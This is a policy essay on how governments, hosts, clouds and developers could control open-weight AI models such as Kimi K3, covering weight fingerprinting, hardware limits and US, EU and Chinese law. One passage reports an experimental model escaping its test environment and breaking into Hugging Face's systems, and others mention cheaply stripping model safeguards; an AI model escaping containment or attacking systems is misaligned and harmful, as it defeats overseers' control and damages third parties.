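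Bin Adil and Aamir's tool looks for fingerprints in a model's weights. It reads between 100 and 300 megabytes of a model whose full download would be 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with a database of known models. Because it reads the same positions in every model, it can also recognise mixtures. If a merged model is 70 percent model A and 30 percent model B, a weight that is 0.10 in A and 0.50 in B will be 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22 in the mixture. The same proportions hold at every position, so a large enough sample can reveal both parents and their shares. The tool gives a probability, or no result when the evidence is unclear. However, the published family tree covers only 55 models, and the tool cannot trace a model to a parent that is missing from the database.

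Other methods compare models' outputs. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives models the same inputs and compares lists of the words or pieces of words that each model ranks as most likely to come next. The similarity score is the number of items on both models' lists divided by the number on either list, so identical lists score 1.

| Models compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A model and its copy compressed to 8 bits per weight | 0.92 |
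| A model and its copy compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| The most similar pair of different models | 0.81 |
| Models trained separately on identical data | 0.48 |
| Models further trained from the same base | 0.39 |
| Models with no documented relationship | 0.22 |

The method recognises compressed copies, though with heavy compression the margin can fall to 0.01. It is less reliable on models that have been trained further. Two models trained separately on the same data look more alike than two derivatives of the same base, so a high score is not proof that one developer copied another's weights. Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the bases of five models that DeepSeek had made by training other models on the output of its R1 model. The right base always ranked first or second, but the average rank of 1.8 means that it came first only once.

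That accuracy is good enough to choose models for closer inspection but not to delete them automatically. Hugging Face has about 3 million models, so a method that wrongly matched one unrelated model in a hundred would flag about 30,000. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* criticises methods that pick the most similar candidate. These methods return a parent model even when the real one is not among the candidates, and return only one for a merged model that has several.

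A host has the files and can combine several methods of tracing a model. An investigator examining an online service usually sees only the model's answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) and *Stemma* (2026) address this problem. *Stemma* sorts a model's answers into a limited set of choices and checks whether a suspect model makes the same choices in the same places. In its tests, it separated related from unrelated models better than earlier methods did. An uploader who knows which method a host uses may still be able to alter a model until the method fails, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists tracing among the field's unsolved problems.

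### Who would notice a removal

Removing a model from Hugging Face affects casual users most. They depend on the site's search, example pictures and Spaces that run a model for them, and few would look for the model through an index on another website. They also depend on other people's modifications. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer of GLM co-wrote, warns that one person can strip a model's safeguards and pass the result to many others. If hosts removed such versions, each user would have to find one elsewhere or strip the safeguards themselves, and many would not bother, even though free tools make this easier.

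A business that already has a model's files can keep running the model after it is removed, although software that fetches it from Hugging Face by name will stop working until someone changes it. Whether the business wants to keep using the model depends mostly on the law. Companies could keep using WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it because its licence still allowed them to, whereas LLaMA's licence had never allowed commercial use. A removal backed by a legal ban would persuade most companies to switch to another model. Some would lose a model they find valuable, including for defence against cyberattacks. Stan reports that Hugging Face itself used a Chinese model in 2026 to investigate a break-in by American models.

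Determined users will turn to ModelScope, a torrent or someone who kept a copy. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 35 hours to download on a 100-megabit connection, which is little obstacle for a group that can afford the machines to run it.

A host has more influence over determined users before it publishes a model than afterwards. If Hugging Face held back the most capable new models until someone had tested them, users would not already have copies of a model that failed. The delay would barely affect most of the site's 3 million models, because few are capable enough to need such a test. But a developer who didn't want to wait could publish on ModelScope first, and anyone could then upload the files to Hugging Face under another name.

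## Control through computing power and business customers

A downloaded song plays on any phone, but few people own a machine that can run the largest open-weight models. A government can therefore still give orders to the companies that run these models for everyone else.

### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

A processor can work quickly only with weights held in its own fast memory. K3's 2.8 trillion four-bit weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Many data-centre processors have 80 gigabytes of memory, so running K3 quickly takes at least 18 of them.

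The released files are slightly larger than this. Moonshot describes their format as MXFP4, in which every 32 four-bit numbers share an eight-bit scaling factor. That comes to 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1.49 terabytes. According to a user's post on Hugging Face, *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, the files also contain some 16-bit numbers and total about 1.56 terabytes. Holding them takes 20 of the 80-gigabyte processors, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. Newer processors hold more. Eight of Nvidia's B300s, which fit in one server, have about 2.3 terabytes in total. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars and draws around 14 kilowatts, more than most homes use at once.

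A normal home computer doesn't have enough memory to hold all of K3's weights, so it would have to read many of them from disk as it runs. Most of the weights belong to 896 groups, called experts, and K3 uses a different 16 of them for each piece of text, so the computer would have to keep fetching new ones. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each piece, which at half a byte each come to 52 gigabytes. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each piece would take more than seven seconds, and an answer of 500 pieces would take about an hour. K3 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which adds to the wait. Keeping the most-used experts in ordinary memory would help, but K3 would still be far too slow for most purposes.

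Smaller models don't have this problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open-weight models, five of which come in compressed versions for ordinary computers. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists file sizes for several popular mid-sized models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Size of weights | A machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
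| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | A server with eight B300 processors |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | 758 gigabytes | A server with eight H200 processors |
| Qwen3.8-27B, at 8 bits per weight | 31 gigabytes | An expensive laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 18 gigabytes | A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory |
| Smallest K2-Horizon model | 2.2 gigabytes | A recent phone |

Rules that work through hardware can affect the first two models in the table, but have almost no effect on the other three.

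### What the operators can see

An inference provider can read every request it receives and every answer it sends back, although many providers promise business customers not to keep them. It also knows which account and payment card each request came from. It can filter requests or close an account, much as the developer of a closed model can. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, lists monitoring for abuse and having a legally identifiable company to hold accountable among the advantages of hosted models. Stout, who wants the United States to abandon export controls on AI, also thinks that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

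Cloud companies that rent out whole machines see much less. They know who pays, how many processors the customer uses and for how long, but usually not what is running on them. Amazon could remove K3 from its list of ready-made models and never notice that a customer had copied the files onto a rented server.

Neither kind of company sees what a business runs on its own servers. Thomson Reuters uses a heavily retrained version of Qwen entirely within its own infrastructure, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses Chinese models only through approved American providers. A rule for inference providers would therefore affect Airbnb's use of Qwen but not Thomson Reuters'.

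Some users do not know which model they are using. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor programming tool, on a version of Kimi, and an American government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in its joint report that companies can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

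Governments could require cloud companies to check their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal targeted training, not running existing models. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rules also increase scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres in other countries. The rules are meant to keep American computing power from China, but they also give companies a reason to find out who their foreign customers are.

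A similar rule for running models might require identification from anyone who rents more than a terabyte of connected processor memory. It would cover K3 as released and exempt most small customers. The check matters because a criminal group that expects to extort millions can easily afford to rent. In 2025, a server with eight H200 processors cost roughly $20 to $40 an hour, or $3,400 to $6,700 a week. But such a group can also evade the check by setting up a front company or renting from a country that does not require one. Even when renters identify themselves truthfully, a cloud company learns little about what they plan to do, since a machine running K3 to plan an intrusion looks much like one running it to answer customers' questions.

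### How much use passes through companies

Nobody has a full count of how people use open-weight models, because use on private servers goes unreported. Many writers rely on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different providers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) states that the marketplace processed 250 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write) in the last full week of November. A year earlier, it had processed 5.4 trillion in a week.

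Published figures for the Chinese share range from about 50 to more than 80 percent, partly because they are calculated from different totals. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, gives 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones in the week of 5 to 11 October, out of a total of 172 trillion, which leaves 66 trillion unassigned. The top five models, all Chinese, account for 81.8 trillion of the Chinese tokens, so the two national totals apparently include only the most popular models. The November figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) explicitly cover the top nine. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports OpenRouter's figures for American companies alone.

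| Period in 2026 | What the calculation compares | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| First week of July | Chinese models with all tokens sent by American companies | 63% |
| July | The same, at a then-record level apart from that week's peak | About 58% |
| 5 to 11 October | Leading Chinese models with all tokens | 50% |
| 5 to 11 October | Leading Chinese models with leading Chinese and American models together | 82% |
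| 16 to 22 November | Six Chinese models in the top nine with all tokens | 53% |

The best current figure for the Chinese models' share is therefore a little over half, and the true share is probably higher because the count omits less popular Chinese models. The figure covers only OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly developers comparing models, and leaves out the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Counting tokens also exaggerates the importance of cheap models that run long automated jobs. OpenRouter found that software agents, which call a model repeatedly to finish one task, sent 79 percent of tokens in November, up from 19 percent in December 2025.

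DeepSeek can serve its own model from China, and an American provider can serve the same model from Virginia, so a Chinese model's share does not show who runs it. An American order to stop serving the model would bind the American provider directly, but would affect DeepSeek's own service only if OpenRouter or the customer also had to obey.

### Mollick's argument

Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, argued in June 2026 that a government could keep companies from hosting or using unapproved models even if individuals still downloaded them. Someone with a forbidden model on a laptop is unlikely to be caught, but a large company has auditors, insurers, business customers who ask about its software, and employees who may report it.

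A company also has less to gain from an unapproved model if it can use an approved one instead. Suppose it spends $2 million a year on an approved model and could do the same work for $500,000 with an unapproved one. Breaking the rule would save $1.5 million, so if the fine is $50 million, the risk is worth taking only when the chance of a fine is below 3 percent. A better or cheaper approved model would reduce the temptation further. But if no approved model can do the work, the company loses far more by obeying and will fight the rule harder.

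The TikTok law is good evidence for Mollick's view, since Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores even after the president told officials not to enforce the ban. But Apple and Google knew when they were offering TikTok, whereas a company that buys software may not know that its supplier built it on Kimi. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the House committee's report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The government could then punish a supplier for a false list, which would be easier than proving where altered weights came from.

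Such a rule's usefulness depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The House committee worries that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models and that ordinary tests may miss hidden differences in how these models behave. Lawful businesses would cause or suffer most of that harm, so a rule that persuaded them to switch models could prevent much of it even if every hobbyist kept a copy of K3.

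The committee compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The equipment was easier to find than a model is to trace, but removing it was still expensive because the government had waited until companies depended on it.

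### American measures since July 2026

The government had considered action before K3. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

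Adding a developer to the Entity List might affect users less than the word "blacklist" suggests, because the list mainly restricts exports to the companies on it. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, was already on the list when Hugging Face used one of its models in 2026. Sanctions could affect users more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised them in July as a possible penalty for copying American models. K3's licence requires large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions on Moonshot could make it illegal for an American provider to do so.

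In July, officials also discussed measures short of a ban, such as limits on government purchases and public warnings about cybersecurity. Lawfare described a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was still considering a ban at the end of August, despite protests from Nvidia and others. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that Washington had not added any of the Chinese developers to the Entity List for copying American models, and was turning to procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors.

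By 20 November, officials had still not restricted or punished the Chinese companies, according to Reuters. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. The same day, the House committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their joint report, which recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and calls for an American open-weight initiative.

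A disclosure rule would cost the government little and would not stop anyone from using a model, but it might discourage well-known companies from using Chinese ones. Airbnb stressed to Reuters that it runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", which suggests that it already sees Chinese models as a risk to its reputation. A small, little-known supplier has less reason to worry. Companies also cannot disclose models they do not know they are using, so the rule would work better alongside a bill of materials.

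### Attackers outside the rules

In a July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models. He said that attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses and that such a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He also denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. He asked for mandatory safety tests, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale copying of American models.

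The House report describes recent attacks on South Korean financial institutions that fit his point. The committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American rule about which models Airbnb may use would not have stopped this attacker.

But a rule for hosts, unlike a rule for business users, could also affect criminals, because they may be customers of legitimate hosting companies. If American inference providers stopped serving a dangerous model, criminals who had used it through them would have to find a foreign provider or rent a machine and run the model themselves. Less skilled attackers might give up. Well-organised groups would probably manage, and a state would barely be affected. The hosting rule therefore answers part of Amodei's objection, but not the part about the most dangerous attackers.

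A model's origin matters much less for preventing attacks than its abilities. If a rule bans Chinese models but leaves equally capable American ones available, attackers can switch to those and do the same damage. An official worried about dependence on China would count that switch as a success. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI publish American open-weight models, but the House committee considers them uncompetitive at the price and performance that businesses want.

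### Competition and defence

Many companies that would have to enforce a ban opposed one. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Hugging Face, OpenAI and several specialist inference providers signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter dated 24 July 2026. The letter argues that open weights let businesses choose a cheaper model for simple work, avoid dependence on one supplier and keep control of their data. Companies also compete to supply the cloud services and chips that run the models.

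The companies have a strong commercial interest in these arguments. Amazon can sell computing power to anyone who runs an open-weight model. Nvidia sells the processors and distributes its own compressed version of K3 for commercial use. The arguments can still be right, and a ban on Chinese models would raise costs for the businesses that now choose them because they are cheap. But the letter never mentions China, and most of its case for competition could still hold under a rule that left American, European and other open-weight models on the market.

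The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of released weights, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Amodei replied that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He thought biology might favour attackers, since a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

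Hugging Face's experience supports the letter's point about defence. During an internal test in 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and then tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because the records were full of attack code and malicious commands. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run without anyone's permission.

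This is a serious drawback, because a security team may have only hours to understand an attack. The problem comes partly from closed models' safeguards, and providers could make exceptions for verified security teams. OpenMined proposes a technical way to prove that such records come from the team's own systems, although it developed the method it is promoting. But a team would have to obtain an exception before it needed one, and the provider could withdraw it. A ban on hosting dangerous models could reduce the harm to defenders by letting vetted teams keep the models on their own servers.

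### Countries with little computing power

Controlling AI models through cloud companies gives most power to the countries where those companies and their data centres are. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. A hospital elsewhere that wants to use a large model usually has to rent a machine abroad. If American law made cloud companies refuse an unapproved model to all their customers, the hospital would lose access to it even if its own government had no objection. CompuServe's customers outside Germany lost access to discussion groups in much the same way in 1995.

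Open weights give these countries some protection against decisions made elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes an American order in June that required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in time, so it switched off the models worldwide. A hospital using an open-weight model could have moved it to another cloud or bought a server. A rule covering the major clouds would remove the first option, and a server for K3 may cost more than the hospital can afford.

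Such a rule might also send customers to Chinese clouds. It would then increase dependence on China outside the United States, a problem that worries some American officials. Limiting the rule to models that had failed a test for specific dangers would reduce this risk, because most hospitals and businesses could keep using their current models.

### How long the hardware barrier lasts

The hardware required for a given ability is falling, and for K3 the fall began almost at once. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the model's experts at 2.5 bits per weight, so they need roughly 0.9 terabytes and fit on one server with eight H200 processors. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the server is still expensive. But two of Apple's best-equipped desktop computers from 2025, which sold for about $9,500 each, had a little over a terabyte of memory between them and might just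 hold a version this small. Wealthy hobbyists may therefore already be able to run K3 at a usable speed, though most people cannot.

New small models matter more than compressed versions of large ones. Alibaba published Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B in early August, and the weights of each take up 51.8 gibibytes at full precision. Anyone who could run the April model could run its successor without buying new hardware. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of weights, often by training a small model on a large one's answers.

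Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best open-weight models that could run on a single gaming processor costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. If the same lag held for the models of July 2026, anyone with a good gaming computer could match K3's results between January and July 2027. The practical lag is probably longer, because the estimate comes from standard tests, and small models may do better on those than in real work. The estimate also predates the latest generation of models, so the lag may have changed.

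Large open-weight models reach new abilities sooner than small ones. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

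Together with Epoch's estimate, this suggests roughly how long control through hardware might last for one ability. If a large open-weight model gains the ability after five months and one that runs on a gaming computer gains it after six to twelve, hosts and cloud providers can restrict it for only one to seven months. The two figures measure different abilities in different years, so the real period could easily be longer. Even a few months could let software companies fix the flaws that a new model can find, if they use the time.

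Large operations will still need a lot of computing power even if they use small models. A laptop that produces 30 tokens a second makes about 2.6 million a day, which may be enough to help one person attack one company. But a criminal who wants thousands of agents working at once needs many machines, and so does anyone selling a service to the public. Rules on clouds and providers will therefore still have some effect on large operations after individuals can run the same model at home, but they will do much less to prevent harm that one person can cause with one copy.

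## Control through developers, and the limits of national law

Rules on hosts and cloud companies become much less effective once a capable model can run on a laptop. A government that wants to keep such a model out of circulation has to act before anyone publishes it, which means regulating the developer.

### Stock and flow

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall a released model. A rule on release therefore does nothing about Kimi K3, which is already published, but it could keep developers from releasing a more dangerous successor.

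Most dangers depend on the most capable model available, and a single release can raise that level for everyone. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many developers could publish a dangerous model. Suppose that each has a 10 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With 50, it is more than 99 percent. Millions of people could post illegal material on the internet, so governments mostly concentrated on removing it and punishing publishers afterwards. When only a handful of developers could publish a dangerous model, a rule can realistically aim to prevent the first publication.

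But such a rule has to cover nearly all developers. If it cuts the risk of a dangerous release from 10 percent to 1 percent for each of four of the five developers, and the fifth is abroad and ignores it, the chance of at least one dangerous release is still about 14 percent. If all five comply, the chance is about 5 percent.

### Who can train a frontier model

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that an American assessor would have to cover roughly five frontier laboratories. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, list five Chinese model families at or near the frontier: DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM. That makes about ten organisations in two countries.

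Cost is one reason there are so few. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for every token of text, and K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025, the total would be about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 processor performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training would take about 16 million processor-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $31 million, and 10,000 processors would finish in a little over two months.

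Hundreds of companies could afford $31 million, but the estimate covers only one successful training run. Developers also pay for staff, data, failed attempts and many smaller experiments. When DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training of its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, it noted that the figure left out earlier research. A newcomer also needs thousands of connected processors for months and people who know how to train models at this scale.

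The United States has tried to keep those processors from Chinese developers since 2022. Processors are a better target for controls than weights because only a few companies make them and they have to be physically shipped. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

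Even so, the chip controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. Graylin and Rosenwasser observe that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and they suspect that the restrictions sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. The narrowing alone doesn't prove that, because Chinese laboratories might have caught up even faster with more chips. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes more moderately that such controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Smuggling also weakens the controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied knowing that a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

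Chip controls affect how many organisations can train a frontier model and how soon, but not what those organisations do with it. They may encourage companies to publish their weights, because a company with too few processors to serve millions of customers can still win users by letting others run its model.

Training also gets cheaper. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the $31 million run would cost little more than $1 million after three years, and far more people could afford it. A rule for developers can therefore delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability in public weights, but probably can't prevent it forever.

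### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including foreign developers. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the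 European Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026.

On the estimate above, K3 would exceed the threshold. It would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Moonshot's licence requires such an agreement from large businesses that sell access to the model.

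The law lets a developer release a model without the Commission's approval. The developer judges the risks, and the Commission can investigate and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order works when the model is on the developer's own servers. If the weights have been published, the developer could do little more than take down its own copy and ask others to take down theirs.

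### What Congress is considering

Three bills in Congress would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who tests the models and how much depends on the results.

| Bill | Who examines the model | What release depends on |
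|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard, though the government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the company | Meeting government safety standards, with a power for the Commerce Secretary to block release |

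Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, is still a discussion draft. Most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. According to its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would impose civil penalties and let states adopt stricter rules. The announcement does not mention open weights.

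Some bills have dealt with open-weight models directly. A 2025 Senate bill would have barred developers from releasing an advanced model, including as open source, unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also covers open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making the model available for others to copy or modify. If customers could previously use a model only through a service, releasing its weights can count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A new assessment is sensible because a model that is safe behind the developer's filters may be dangerous without them. The bill defines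 a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

The July bill's thresholds are a bigger problem than its definitions. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. By the earlier calculation, K3 would exceed that only if Moonshot had trained it on about 160 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Qwen3, or had used a lot of compute in later stages of training. So K3 was probably large enough to fall under the European rule but not the American bill.

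The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing. Independent assessment would apply only to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Moonshot would almost certainly fall below those figures. These limits protect small companies from heavy costs, but testing models' abilities would catch dangerous ones more reliably than measuring how much they cost.

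The executive branch has acted ahead of Congress. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyberattack abilities. By October, the administration was operating what *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models needed approval. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act largely as a way to put this practice into law.

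Any such system depends on having enough skilled testers. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test before release is effective only if the government's testing centre can keep up with every new model. It thinks the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, because there are so few laboratories to cover.

These measures would have the least effect on the Chinese models that started the dispute. If Congress stopped every American developer from publishing weights tomorrow, the most capable downloadable model would still be Chinese. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China but would push governments, universities and startups elsewhere towards Chinese models. An American rule could still reach a foreign model's hosts and business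 users in the United States. It could also protect against the theft of closed American models, which anyone could download if a thief published their weights.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department was responding to a possible way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that people born abroad make up as much as 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories, although the order did not cover those who had become citizens. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

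Anthropic could comply in time only by switching off both models for everyone. Yahoo had been able to estimate where its visitors were, but nationality is much harder to infer, since location data doesn't distinguish a French citizen in Ohio from an American there.

The next day Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone run it for any purpose, and advertised that businesses anywhere could run it on their own machines. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these releases a response to the order. But nobody trains a model like GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order affected, at most, when Zhipu published the model and how it advertised it.

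These events do illustrate the limits of national law. A letter from Washington took two American models offline worldwide, but the same department had no comparable power over GLM-5.2. The easiest models to control were those whose developer could already monitor users, close accounts and repair safeguards.

The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is difficult to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but if officials wanted better safeguards, the temporary restriction may also have been an effective way to get them.

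How much harm the order prevented depends on whether attackers switched to other models. An attacker who lost access to Mythos 5 could have switched to GLM-5.2, but would have lost some ability if GLM-5.2 was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Nobody has reliably measured how many users switched or what they did next. The damage to trust may last longer than any protection the order gave. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and companies learned from the order that access to American AI can disappear overnight. They add that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has since advised its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

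### China's choices

Whether the flow continues depends largely on the Chinese government, which has regulated AI services for years. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must pass a security assessment and register the model with the internet regulator. Developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that review before launch does not prevent fast progress.

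China's assessment is less like the American proposals than they suggest. It focuses heavily on what a service tells its users, including about politics, and a model can pass it and still help someone hack a foreign bank. It also applies to services for the public in China, so it does not obviously cover a developer that posts weights for foreigners to download. But it shows that the Chinese government knows who the developers are and can make them wait for permission, so it would have little trouble identifying them if it decided to stop the publication of dangerous models.

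The Chinese government has so far had good reasons not to stop its laboratories from publishing weights. Published weights spread Chinese technology to foreign businesses that would never send their data to a server in China. Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates both build on Qwen. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights.

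On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

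The draft therefore leaves models that have already been released alone, but it could give a ministry control over new releases, because the ministry can delay or refuse even a simplified licence. The American order in June took the opposite approach and restricted access to a hosted model. The Chinese approach fits the technology better in this respect, because a developer can later cut off a foreigner's access to a hosted model but can't take back files.

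Much depends on how the ministry would use the power. It could approve nearly everything and use the licences mainly to keep records, or it could hold back the best models to preserve a commercial advantage, for reasons unrelated to safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

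### How American export law treats published weights

American export controls usually don't apply to published information, including most published software. Under the Commerce Department's rules, software counts as published once the public can get it and share it without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough.

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied this principle to AI with a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule exempted all open-weight models, and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Artificial Intelligence Models* and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before most companies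 had to comply.

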